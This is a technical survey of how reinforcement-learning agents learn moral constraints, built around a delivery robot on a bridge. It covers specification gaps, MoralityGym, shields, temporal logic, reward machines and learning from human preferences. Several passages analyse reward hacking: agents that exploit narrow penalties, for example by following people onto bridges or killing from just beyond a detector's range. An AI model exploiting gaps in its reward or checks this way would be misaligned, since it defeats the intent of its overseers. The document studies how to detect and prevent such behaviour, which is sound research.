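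Alcaraz also says that norm avoidance is not an issue in safe and constrained reinforcement learning, since these fields typically deal with regular constraints. This is true by definition for a constraint without exceptions, because nothing can defeat it. But many constraints have conditions, and a condition can work like an exception. "Drive slowly when people are nearby" forbids the same things as "drive slowly unless nobody is nearby". A robot with this constraint could shut a door to keep people out and then drive at any speed. That might be a sensible precaution, or it might lock people out of a room they need. Either way, a cost function that registers speeding only near people would record no cost.

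## Detecting that the learned rule is too narrow

Dargasz counts pushes with the penalty function itself, so a robot that follows people across the bridge scores zero, just like one that waits. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a robot has learned not to push people, however many episodes are tested.

If a robot's return is higher than any obedient policy could achieve, the robot must be breaking the intended rule somewhere. In the earlier example of a person walking across the bridge, a robot gets a return of 0.229 by waiting for the bridge to clear and 0.349 by following the person, so a robot that averages 0.349 can't be waiting. A lower return is inconclusive, because a robot can break the rule and also waste time. To calculate the best obedient return, though, the designer needs a written version of the intended rule.

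### Comparing two verdicts

That written version can also serve as a direct test:

1. Someone who hasn't seen the reward function writes the intended rule as a program that labels any action in any state as a violation or not.
2. The designer runs the trained agent and records every state and action.
3. The designer applies both the independent rule and the penalty function to each record, and lists the cases where they disagree.
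4. People look at those cases and decide whether the agent did anything wrong.

Suppose the independent rule is the one Dargasz's judge applies, which forbids stepping onto the bridge or moving along it while someone else is there. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 moves by a robot that follows people.

| | Penalty applies | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the independent rule | 0 | 180 |
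| Keeps the independent rule | 0 | 820 |

The left column adds up to the violation count, which is zero. People need to review the 180 moves in the top right cell, and any they object to reveal a specification gap. The bottom left cell must be zero here, because the robot can only push someone by stepping onto an occupied bridge. A nonzero count there would mean one of the programs contains a mistake.

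The 820 moves in the bottom right may include violations that both programs miss, such as frightening someone on the bank, so reviewers should also check a random sample of these moves. If they check n moves and find no violations, the share of violations could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean checks, there could still be up to about 25 violations among the 820.

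Dargasz's program already detects such disagreements but doesn't use them to correct what the agent counts as pushing. When her judge finds a violation, it sends the agent feedback, which can only add a duty or reorder the existing ones. An agent that already has the duty not to push people disregards the feedback, and she notes that this may happen frequently. A log of the disregarded messages would have filled in the top right cell.

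Dargasz also describes a case where the judge and the agent differ on whom to rescue first. The judge's rule is to start with whoever fell in earliest, but the agent learned to start with whoever is nearest, which means that if it pushes someone in on its way to a rescue, it pulls that person out first. She thinks this is reasonable in the circumstances, so the judge's rule may be the one that needs changing.

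The independent rule should also come from a different source than the rule it checks. Dargasz wrote several judges that rank the duties differently, but they all use the same module to translate a duty into permitted moves, so comparing them would not test what counts as pushing.

### When the independent rule is too broad

Suppose the reviewers object to the 70 of the 180 moves in which the robot walked right behind someone, and accept the other 110, in which it stepped onto the bridge just as someone was stepping off the far end. Then the penalty misses 70 moves it should cover, and the independent rule forbids 110 acceptable ones.

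If the designer had skipped the review and turned the independent rule straight into a penalty, the robot would have learned to wait unnecessarily in those 110 cases. When the rule is used only to choose cases for review, checking them just takes up some of the reviewers' time. A test rule should therefore be too broad rather than too narrow, because reviewers can dismiss a false alarm but never see a case that the rule leaves out. But it shouldn't be so broad that it flags every move near the river, because the reviewers would then have to watch everything.

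Sorting the flagged moves by distance and direction makes them easier to review, and may show where reviewers separate permitted moves from prohibited ones. If the designer then rewrites the independent rule to fit the reviewers' answers, the revised rule needs testing on new cases, because it was written to agree with the old ones.

### Listing the blocked moves

If the agent has a filter, the designer can examine the filter's learned rule without running any episodes. Dargasz lists the states in her one-bridge layout where the filter estimates the risk of some move at more than 0.8, the threshold for blocking it. The listed moves lead onto the tile where the person is standing. The list has no entry for stepping onto the bridge when the person is further along, which shows that the learned rule is narrower than the intended one.

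Most of the estimates are close to 1, but some fall when a bystander is near the robot. When the robot is on the lowest tile of the bridge and about to step up onto someone, the estimate is normally about 1.00. It drops to 0.84 when a second person, who makes no difference to the push, is standing right behind the robot. In another entry, a bystander next to the robot lowers the estimate to 0.81. A slightly larger drop would have let the robot push someone, so these drops may be the beginning of a generalisation gap.

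To check for a generalisation gap more directly, the designer can make the same list for a layout that wasn't in the training. For the swapped bridges, this list would probably have shown, before the robot pushed anyone, that the filter did not block the way onto the newly occupied tile.

An agent without a filter has no blocked moves to list, but the designer can list the move it chooses in each state. This is weaker evidence, since the agent may avoid a push only because its route leads elsewhere. Complete lists also quickly become impractical. If a robot and four people could each stand on any tile of a nine-by-nine map, there would be about 3.5 billion arrangements. There are fewer if people can walk only on certain paths, but in most realistic settings the designer would still have to list only a sample of states.

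### Near misses

The designer can measure how close the robot comes to pushing someone, rather than only counting pushes. The simplest measure is the robot's distance from the nearest person at each step. A robot that follows people across the bridge will often be one tile away, whereas one that waits on the bank will usually be farther away.

Another measure is the time until contact:

time to contact = distance / closing speed

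If the robot follows a person at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to contact is infinite, however close they are. By this measure, following is perfectly safe, just as it is under the push penalty. Each measure of near misses defines the rule in its own way, so the designer should use more than one.

Evaluators can also check whether an agent's behavior clusters just outside what the penalty covers. In the survival game described earlier, agents lost reward for killing hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. If a trained agent made most of its kills from exactly five tiles, it would probably have learned where the detector's limit is. Kills might cluster at that distance for some other reason, so an agent trained without the penalty would be a useful comparison.

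Near misses reveal a specification gap if people object to them and the penalty doesn't cover them. A sharp rise in near misses in a new layout can also be a sign of a generalisation gap before anyone gets hurt. The designer should keep at least one measure of near misses out of the reward, because a robot that loses reward for coming within one tile may learn to stay exactly two tiles away.

### Chosen states and changed odds

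Dargasz's simulator lets a tester place the agent and the people anywhere. In one test, she put the agent next to a person on the bridge, with nobody in the water. The agent waited until the person had taken a step, then continued across. Under the judge's rule it should have stayed where it was, so this one trial shows which of the two readings of "do not push" the agent had learned. A thousand episodes without a push could not have shown this.

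A tester can also reveal a generalisation gap by creating situations that never occurred in training, as Dargasz did by swapping the bridges. But the tester has to think of the situation and make sure that only one duty applies. Dargasz also started the agent repeatedly in a state where one person was in the water and another was in the way on the bridge. In three sets of 1,000 episodes, the agent pushed people 456, 458 and 450 times. These pushes aren't evidence of a narrow rule, because the agent had learned to put the rescue first.

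In those tests, a collision knocked the person into the water only half the time. If the outcome of each collision was independent of the others, the counts imply about 910 collisions per 1,000 episodes. Raising the probability of a fall to 1 for testing would include every collision in the count.

Lowering the probability that a shoved person falls in, then retraining the agent, tests whether the penalty is for the contact or for the harm. With the earlier figures, shoving returns 0.430 before any penalty and following returns 0.349. At a weight of 1 and a probability of 5 percent, a penalty for the harm subtracts an average of only 0.05 per shove. Shoving still returns 0.380, more than following, so the retrained robot would shove people. A robot penalised by the same amount for every shove, harmful or not, would keep following them. If the designer meant to forbid shoving whether or not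 anyone falls in, the change in behaviour reveals a specification gap.

Changing these odds can't reveal crowding, which involves no contact.

### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 test environments that score moral behaviour separately from task success. They model variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills fewer. The agent moves on a grid and has to reach a goal. It earns 100 for arriving, loses 1 for each step and loses 100 if it comes to harm. It can switch the track when next to a lever, and it can push an adjacent person, animal or robot one cell. The task reward doesn't depend on harm to anyone else.

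The moral score comes from a ranked list of norms, which Rosen and colleagues call a morality chain. A norm can concern an action ("do not push"), an outcome ("humans should not be harmed"), a causal link ("agent should not cause harm") or the amount of harm. Each norm gets a score M between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance. The *morality metric* is their weighted average:

metric = Σ wᵢMᵢ / Σ wᵢ

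The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm's weight is 1 plus the total weight of the norms below it, all divided by a small number such as 0.01. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, so a change of one percentage point on the higher norm outweighs anything the agent does about the lower one.

In one environment, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it diverts the trolley, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. The table applies the formula to two possible rankings of the norms "avoid personal harm" and "minimise harm".

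| Choice | Deaths | Metric with personal harm first | Metric with total harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, almost the same as an agent that saves two of them. A high overall score can therefore hide a complete failure on a lower-ranked norm, although Rosen and colleagues also report the score for each norm.

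They compared four trained agents with one that acts at random. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned from the task reward alone. Shaped PPO learned from the task reward minus a moral cost, the familiar weighted penalty. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, are safe reinforcement-learning methods designed to keep the cost below a limit. The table gives the range of average scores over 14 combinations of layout and morality chain.

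| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.019 | 0.520 |
| Shaped PPO | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| CPO | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Random | 0.051 | 0.955 |

Shaped PPO did best in all 14. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random behaviour in 13 of them, and CPO did worse than random in two. The random agent scored 0.955 in a layout where the agent can push someone, pull a lever or sacrifice itself. This agent had learned nothing, so a high score on this metric isn't enough to show that an agent has learned a norm.

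Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe reinforcement-learning methods often fail in such dilemmas. That fairly describes PPO-Lagrangian's scores, but the comparison between methods is less clear. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers ran shaped PPO on a different software library and with different settings from the two safe methods, and trained each agent with only three random seeds. Some of the difference in scores may come from the software.

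The scores for individual norms are easier to interpret. PPO did well at avoiding harm to itself and badly at protecting humans, as we would expect from a reward that subtracts 100 only when the agent comes to harm. Shaped PPO and CPO did well at protecting humans and badly at avoiding harm to themselves.

### Whether MoralityGym can expose an act-only reading

The published experiments couldn't detect that a learned rule was narrower than the designer intended, because the training cost and the test metric come from the same morality chain. If the designer also wanted the agent not to harm people in other ways, but the chain contained only "do not push", an agent that never pushed anyone would still score a perfect 1, however many people it killed with the lever.

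A smaller gap is that both the cost and the metric ignore repeat violations of norms about actions, outcomes and causes. The agent incurs a cost only the first time it violates such a norm in an episode, and the metric records only whether a violation occurred. Under "do not push", once the agent has pushed one person, pushing another changes neither its cost nor its score. A norm about the amount of harm would count any further injuries.

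The software allows a better test. Each environment reports the relevant events separately from the cost, so a researcher could train an agent with "do not push" and then score it on a chain that includes deaths. An agent that had learned only about pushing could score 1 on the first norm and close to 0 on the second.

Most trolley problems make it hard to tell whether an agent has learned too narrow a rule, because every option harms someone. An agent that diverts the trolley and kills three people may have learned only not to push, or it may rank avoiding personal harm above saving lives. The two would behave differently if the lever led to an empty track. An agent that cared about deaths at all would pull the lever, since it could save everyone without pushing anybody. Researchers can set up this case by editing a configuration file.

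None of the four kinds of norm covers putting someone at risk without harming them. Rosen and colleagues say their framework could include norms about states. A researcher could therefore add a norm against standing too close to people, but would first have to see the need for it.

MoralityGym could also help find generalisation gaps. Rosen and colleagues show 11 layouts, each with variants that differ in the number and kind of characters. A researcher could train an agent on some variants and test it on others, for example with the people in unfamiliar places. The published scores are averages over variants, and none comes from such a test.

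## Enforcing the rule with action filters and formal specifications

A designer whose robot keeps pushing people can retrain it or install a *shield*, a program that checks every move before the robot makes it. The shield limits which moves the robot can carry out without changing what it has learned, so somebody still has to decide which moves to block.

### Computing a shield

Bloem and colleagues had already proposed shields for ordinary control systems when Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to agents that learn. Their method starts from a *specification*, which defines what must never happen, and an *abstraction*, which is a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. The model can leave out probabilities and rewards, but it has to allow for everything that could really happen. A program then builds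 the shield in three steps:

1. It combines the specification and the model into a game. The agent and the environment take turns, the environment may do anything the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification.
2. It finds the *winning region*, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
3. In each state, it blocks every action that could take the agent out of the winning region.

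Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. An open valve adds between one and two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds at the highest inflow could bring the tank to 100. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit was computed from a game with 602 states rather than written into the specification.

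They prove that the agent never breaks the specification as long as the model is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation that the agent might be unable to prevent.

On Dargasz's bridge, this second property is a problem for a designer who wants more than the specification requires. Suppose the specification is "never push anyone". If we assume that people don't walk into the robot, it can avoid pushing anyone from any state by standing still. The shield therefore needs to block only moves onto an occupied tile, and because it interferes as little as possible, it will let the robot follow people across.

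The shield would keep a wider margin around people if the robot needed room to brake. If the robot slid one more tile after it began to brake, the shield would keep it from getting close enough to slide into someone. But the size of that margin would depend on the robot's stopping distance, not on how close people want a robot to come.

### Why Dargasz's shield inherited the narrow rule

Dargasz uses the network trained on the push penalty to predict whether the next move will push someone, instead of computing her shield from a model. The agent ranks its moves by preference, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that it classifies as safe.

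Entering an occupied bridge carried no penalty in itself, so nothing trained the network to rate it as risky. Dargasz suggests that a filter looking further ahead could teach the agent to keep a greater distance. In her simulation this would probably make little difference, because the robot can stop at any time and people walk predictably.

She also assumes that at most one move in any state can push someone. The network estimates a risk for each move separately, so in principle it could block two. But she trained it to find the single move most likely to cause a push, so it is unclear whether it would block both moves if the robot stood between two people.

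She could easily have enforced the wider rule by basing the penalty on it, because the moral judge in her simulation is a program that already contains that rule. She acknowledges this, but she eventually wants a human to be the judge, and nobody will have written down that person's understanding of "do not push".

### A threshold that blocks nothing

The shield blocks a move only if the estimated risk is above 0.8. In Dargasz's main layout, stepping onto a person always pushes them into the water, so the correct estimate is 1 and the exact threshold hardly matters.

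If contact caused a push only half the time and the network learned this perfectly, its estimate for walking into someone would be 0.5. That is below the shield's threshold of 0.8, so the shield would block nothing, and on average half of collisions would put someone in the river. By comparison, a penalty of weight 1 was enough to stop the robot from following people once the risk of a push reached 12 percent.

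This didn't happen in Dargasz's tests. In some of them, contact caused a push half the time, but she kept the network she had trained when contact always caused one. Its estimates would have stayed close to 1, so it would protect people better than an accurate network.

A lower threshold would fix this particular problem. In the first entries of Dargasz's list of blocked moves, the network rates harmless moves at about 0.02 or less, so a threshold of 0.1 would still have let them through. However, a limit on each move doesn't limit the total risk. If the robot makes 20 moves that each carry an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one push is

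1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

le Court et al. (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the total instead. Their shield guarantees a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, both during training and afterwards. They don't discount later violations, so a push at step 50 counts as much as a push at step 1. The guarantee requires that the designer already knows how the environment behaves wherever safety is at stake, which for pedestrians is a lot to ask.

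Someone also has to choose the limit. Dargasz calls such thresholds "ethical hyperparameters" and argues that programmers shouldn't set them on their own, because the choice is moral. She would prefer the agent to learn them from the moral judge, but leaves open how.

### Adding the shield after training

A shield can remove unsafe options before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues think the second arrangement has a big advantage because it works on an already trained agent, which needs no information about the shield.

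Dargasz's blocked-bridge test shows how this can prevent the robot from doing its task. A person stands motionless on one of two bridges. Dargasz first trained the robot's route without the shield, and it learned to take the shorter way across the occupied bridge. She then switched the shield on and ran 1,000 episodes from the top left corner. The robot pushed nobody, but it delivered no parcels. It kept trying to step onto the bridge, and the shield kept stopping it. Because the person never moved, the robot was in the same situation each time, and its policy selected the same action.

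The agent described earlier, which took the other bridge and delivered in all 1,000 episodes, had learned its route with the shield on. She notes that Neufeld and colleagues had the same difficulty with their supervising program.

The failure to deliver is at least easy to notice, but training with the shield on also lets the agent learn what the shield doesn't block. If the person had been walking across the bridge, following one tile behind might have been the quickest permitted route. The blocked-bridge test can't reveal this because the person in it stands still, so a shield against pushing and a shield against entering occupied bridges would both have sent the robot to the other bridge.

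The designer also can't safely remove the shield after training. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer can either penalise the agent for its original choice or let it keep the reward the safe action earned. If the agent keeps the reward, it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, so they leave the shield on in both cases.

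### Writing the bridge rule in temporal logic

Designers often write specifications in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which describes how facts may change over time. An LTL formula starts from simple propositions that are true or false at each step. Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), it uses operators for time:

- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- G p means that p is true now and at every later step.
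- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen eventually.

For a layout with one bridge, let *push* mean that the robot's move knocks someone into the water. The act-only rule is then

G ¬push

The rule that Dargasz's judge applies needs three other propositions. Let *other* mean that another person is on the bridge, *on* that the robot is on it, and *stay* that the robot chooses not to move. The rule is

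G((other ∧ ¬on) → X ¬on) ∧ G((other ∧ on) → stay)

In words, if someone else is on the bridge and the robot isn't, the robot must stay off it at the next step. If both are on the bridge, the robot must stay where it is.

A penalty on the situation could miss a shove, because the person was no longer on the bridge afterwards. With the operator X, the formula compares two successive steps, so it detects a violation as soon as the robot moves onto a bridge that was occupied at the previous step.

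The table shows a robot following someone across.

| Step | Other person on bridge | Robot on bridge | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

This sequence satisfies the act-only formula but breaks the wider one at step 1. Both formulas describe safety properties, so a program can turn either into a shield. It couldn't do the same for a liveness property such as G(water → F rescued), which requires that everyone who falls in is eventually rescued.

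Rules that look sensible separately can together stop a robot from doing its task. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot may never stay on the bridge for more than 20 steps, to keep it from blocking the way. In the model, anyone can step onto the bridge at any time and stay there. If someone did so while the robot was crossing, one rule would force the robot to stand still and the other would force it to leave. The shield can prevent this conflict only by keeping the robot off the bridge altogether, even when the bridge is empty, so the robot obeys both rules but never carries a parcel across.

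*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a way to verify in advance that a shield will have a safe action available in every state. This check should expose the conflict here, since a robot already on the bridge could run out of permitted moves. The designer might then assume that nobody steps onto the bridge while the robot is crossing. That would allow the robot to use the bridge, but the guarantee would no longer hold if somebody stepped on during the crossing.

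### Turning a formula into a reward

A designer can also use the formula to train the agent. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) propose *reward machines*, small automata that track what has happened and assign rewards based on it. The paper shows how to automatically translate specifications in LTL and several other formal languages into these machines.

A reward machine has a set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states and a rule for giving rewards. Both rules depend on which propositions are currently true. The following machine covers the part of the bridge rule about stepping onto the bridge. It starts in the state "clear" and gives a reward of 1 for a delivery unless it is in the state "violated".

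| Machine is in | What is true now | Machine moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | someone else is on the bridge and the robot isn't | Keep off |
| Clear | anything else | Clear |
| Keep off | the robot is on the bridge | Violated |
| Keep off | the robot is off the bridge, which is still occupied | Keep off |
| Keep off | the bridge is empty | Clear |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

The reward now depends on the past. Two robots can reach the same delivery point with the same people in the same places, but only the one that kept off the occupied bridge receives the reward. Ordinary learning algorithms assume that the current state contains everything that matters for future rewards. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes the standard solution of adding the machine's state to the agent's description of its situation. Standard methods such as Q-learning then work again.

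Under this machine, following someone across returns 0 instead of 0.349, and shoving also returns 0, so waiting is best at 0.229. The designer didn't have to choose a penalty weight. A machine built from G ¬push wouldn't need one either, but it would reward the robot for following, so following would have the highest return, as it did with the original penalty.

One weakness of the machine is that the robot can't earn any more reward after it breaks the rule, so it has no reason to avoid breaking it again or pushing someone. The designer would need to add a separate penalty for these actions.

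Chance causes another problem. *Skill Machines* assumes that actions have predictable results, so the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose that crossing at once takes the robot as long as following someone, but has a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule. The expected reward for crossing is 0.95 × 0.349, or about 0.331. Waiting never breaks the rule, but its expected reward is only 0.229. The robot therefore takes the risk, because later deliveries bring less reward.

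A reward machine that gives a reward only at the end leaves the agent little to learn from. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys methods that add smaller rewards for progress along the way. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) extends reward machines to a logic that can handle measured quantities and time limits, and treats the measurements as noisy. A designer could use this logic for a rule such as "stay at least two metres from anyone on the bridge", which might capture the objection to crowding better than either of our formulas, though someone would still have to choose the distance.

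Dargasz thinks that deriving rewards from LTL would probably reduce reward hacking. She is right about the reward for each rescue, which could lead the robot to push people into the water. The formula G(water → F rescued) gives it no such incentive, because the formula holds automatically if nobody falls in. But automatic translation only removes mistakes that people make while writing the reward, not mistakes in the formula.

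She also sees a trade-off. An agent trained on a formula may discover better strategies than its human judges had in mind, but the judges may not accept them. She suggests starting with a reward derived from LTL and then revising the formula based on human feedback.

### Estimating later violations

Computing a shield requires a model of the environment, and nobody has a reliable one for a busy street. An alternative is a *safety critic*, usually a neural network, that learns from experience how likely an action is to lead to a violation later, and sometimes how serious the violation would be. Designers typically train it alongside the agent, on the same data, with a signal that marks each violation.

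In a simple version, the critic's estimate for a move satisfies

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · E[risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the move itself pushes someone and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state and a′ is the move the agent then makes. Suppose that in 5 percent of crossings the person in front stops abruptly and the robot walks into them. Dargasz's one-step filter would rate stepping onto the bridge behind them as harmless, since that move pushes nobody. A critic would rate it at 0.05. With a threshold of 0.01, it would block the move and the robot would wait.

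This widens the rule in practice, but only while following people is dangerous. The risk estimate depends on how the robot itself behaves later, so if it learns to leave a gap and stop in time, the estimate falls towards zero and the critic allows it to follow people again. That should satisfy a designer who only wants to keep people out of the river, but a designer who also objects to crowding needs a different signal.

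A critic also needs examples of violations to learn from, and these are acceptable in a simulation but not on a real bridge. Like any trained network, it can learn a rule that fits only the situations it has seen. Dargasz recommends critics as one way to improve her filter and mentions a version by Srinivasan and colleagues that would fit her current design, but she reports no results from using one.

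### What the guarantee covers

A shield computed from G ¬push should still work when the bridges are swapped, the change that made Dargasz's filter fail. The program looks up where the person is standing, so it does not matter which bridge they stood on during training. Formal methods can thus remove the generalisation gap from the filter, but the rest of the agent may still generalise poorly, as the route policy did when Dargasz retrained only the filter.

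Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review shielding as a method that "ensures provable safety". The proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent wins if the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield need not block anything after that. If the model has people always walking forwards and someone turns round, the robot may lose its protection when it is needed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is part of a line of work that learns the model instead of assuming it. Shields can then be used in more places, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

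Each proposition also needs to be true exactly when the event it names happens. If *push* is true only when a bumper sensor detects contact, a robot that shoves someone with a crate satisfies G ¬push at every step. Even with perfect sensors, the robot can follow people across the bridge all day without violating the formula. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning the best policy while satisfying a given specification, so this robot counts as safe under their definition.

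A short formula is at least easier to argue about than a neural network, though the shield itself may not be. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) observes that people often find automatically computed shields as hard to interpret as the learned systems they guard. But before the robot is trained, a designer can list short sequences of moves that the formula permits, such as the four steps in the table above, and show them to the people who use the bridge, who could then object to the formula if they don't want to be followed.

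## Learning the intended rule from human judgement

People who object to a formula can tell the designer that something is missing, but somebody still has to put the missing part into words. They may find it easier to choose between two recordings of the robot, or to show how they would cross the bridge themselves. Several methods infer a reward or a constraint from such choices and demonstrations.

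Dargasz suggests one of them, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for her own agent. Her moral judge's feedback teaches the agent which duties it has, but her hand-written reward function determines what each duty means in practice. Under her proposal, the judge's feedback would also train the reward. An earlier paper on the project, *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), gave the agent a duty to wait when someone is on the bridge and assumed a ready-made list of the moves that fulfil each duty in each state. In Dargasz's 2025 thesis, the duty became not to push anyone, and a penalty for pushing replaced the list in defining what fulfils the duty.

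### Comparing two recordings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long. People picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. A neural network called a *reward model* learned to give each step a reward r̂, so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. If r̂(A) is the total for clip A, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

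P(A over B) = e^r̂(A) / (e^r̂(A) + e^r̂(B))

Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on those rewards, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then spent between 30 minutes and five hours comparing clips. With this feedback, agents learned most of the tasks, which included Atari games and simulated robotics, without receiving the real reward.

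On the bridge, suppose a person compares two whole episodes. In one, the robot follows somebody across and delivers its parcel. In the other, it waits until the bridge is clear and then delivers. Under Dargasz's reward both episodes add up to 1, since the formula doesn't discount, so the model predicts a preference for waiting with probability 0.5. If the person does prefer waiting, the model could fit this answer better by adding a penalty x for stepping onto an occupied bridge:

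P(waiting over following) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Once x exceeds about 0.12, again ignoring discounting of the penalty, waiting has the higher return and the robot stops following people.

The size of x depends on how consistently people answer. If 53 percent of the answers favour waiting, the best-fitting x is about 0.12, which is barely enough. At 90 percent it is ln 9, or about 2.2. A mild preference that nearly everyone shares can thus produce a larger penalty than a strong objection from a bare majority. (Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, which would change these figures somewhat.)

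Most pairs of episodes don't affect x at all. Let n_A and n_B be the number of times the robot steps onto an occupied bridge in each episode. The penalty changes the difference between the two totals by

−x(n_A − n_B)

If the bridge is empty in both episodes, this is zero, and the predicted probability is the same for every x. The person's answer may contain information about speed or route, but not about following people. The same is true if the robot follows someone once in each episode, because the penalty cancels out. A comparison between shoving and waiting does involve x, but the existing penalty for pushing already explains why people prefer waiting. A neural network doesn't have a separate setting for x, so an answer about something else may still shift its estimate for following, but that shift wouldn't be based on anyone's judgement about following.

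To learn about following, the reward model therefore needs a pair in which the robot follows in one episode and waits in the other. Christiano and colleagues take pairs from the agent's own behaviour and choose those on which several reward models disagree most. They call this selection method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse in some tasks. It also can't supply the needed pair if the robot always follows people, because none of the robot's episodes show it waiting.

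### Correcting the written reward

Even with the right pair, the model can fit the person's preference in more than one way. Instead of penalising the step onto the bridge, it could add 0.1 for every step the robot stands still on the bank, which would also make the waiting episode score higher. But a robot that never set off would then collect a return of 1, compared with about 0.57 for waiting four steps and delivering. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training helps with such loopholes, since a person who sees that the robot never sets off can mark a delivery as better.

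*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that favours the penalty from the start. The designer supplies a written reward and a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a few simple rules. People compare episodes of the trained agent with episodes of the reference policy, and the method learns a correction to add to the written reward. Training keeps the correction close to zero where the written reward already ranks a pair as people do, and is otherwise biased towards lowering the reward of the episode people liked less.

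If the reference policy waits at occupied bridges and the trained robot follows people, the comparisons will show exactly the disputed situation. The written reward is higher for following (0.349) than for waiting (0.229), so a person who prefers waiting contradicts it, and the method lowers the reward for steps in the episode where the robot follows people. The method changes the reward for a delivery only slightly, because both episodes end in one.

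The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems in which a flawed reward was known to cause trouble. In one, an agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic. The written reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, much as a penalty for pushing omits crowding, and the trained agent keeps strict rules even when infections are low. By the end of training, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, on all four problems.

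These results are encouraging, but a program that knew the true reward supplied all the comparisons, with some random errors. The results show what the method can do when most of the comparisons are correct, but not whether people would be that accurate. The repaired reward also had weaknesses in a simulation of insulin treatment, where longer training on it eventually made the results worse.

Learning from comparisons can close the specification gap if people see the right cases and object to them. But what they object to may depend on what the designer asks. If the instructions describe a good robot as one that delivers quickly without pushing anyone, contractors may well prefer the robot that follows people, and the instructions will have reintroduced the encoded rule.

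The generalisation gap can also reappear in the reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, inconsistent answers and information missing from the agent's observations all make a reward model more likely to learn the wrong thing. An agent that optimises such a model moves into situations unlike the ones people compared, where the predicted reward is high and the true reward is low. If every clip of following showed the same bridge, the model might penalise using that bridge, just as Dargasz's filter learned to block one tile.

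### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

People can also demonstrate the task. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the designer has a model of the environment and a reward for the task, but doesn't know which constraints the demonstrators follow. Their method looks for the constraint that best explains why the demonstrators passed up more rewarding routes.

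It assumes that people choose a path more often the higher its reward. Under a constraint C, the probability of a path ξ with reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

if C allows the path, and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that C allows. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. Since the rewards of the demonstrated paths are fixed, the best constraint is one that forbids none of them and makes Z(C) as small as possible. In other words, it rules out the most attractive paths that nobody took.

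The table applies this to ten demonstrators who all wait for the bridge to clear. It treats shoving, following and waiting as the only paths and uses their returns (0.430, 0.349 and 0.229) as rewards.

| Constraint | Paths allowed | Probability of waiting | Likelihood of ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | shove, follow, wait | 0.30 | 0.000006 |
| Don't push | follow, wait | 0.47 | 0.0005 |
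| Don't step onto an occupied bridge | wait | 1 | 1 |

The demonstrations are strong evidence for the wider rule, although nobody wrote it down. But the method relies on the assumed task reward. If the demonstrators waited because they were in no hurry, the method would wrongly infer a prohibition.

A constraint that forbade everything the demonstrators didn't do would fit the demonstrations at least as well as any other. Scobee and Sastry avoid choosing it by considering only simple constraints, each on a single state, action or feature. Their method adds these one at a time and stops when another would barely improve the fit.

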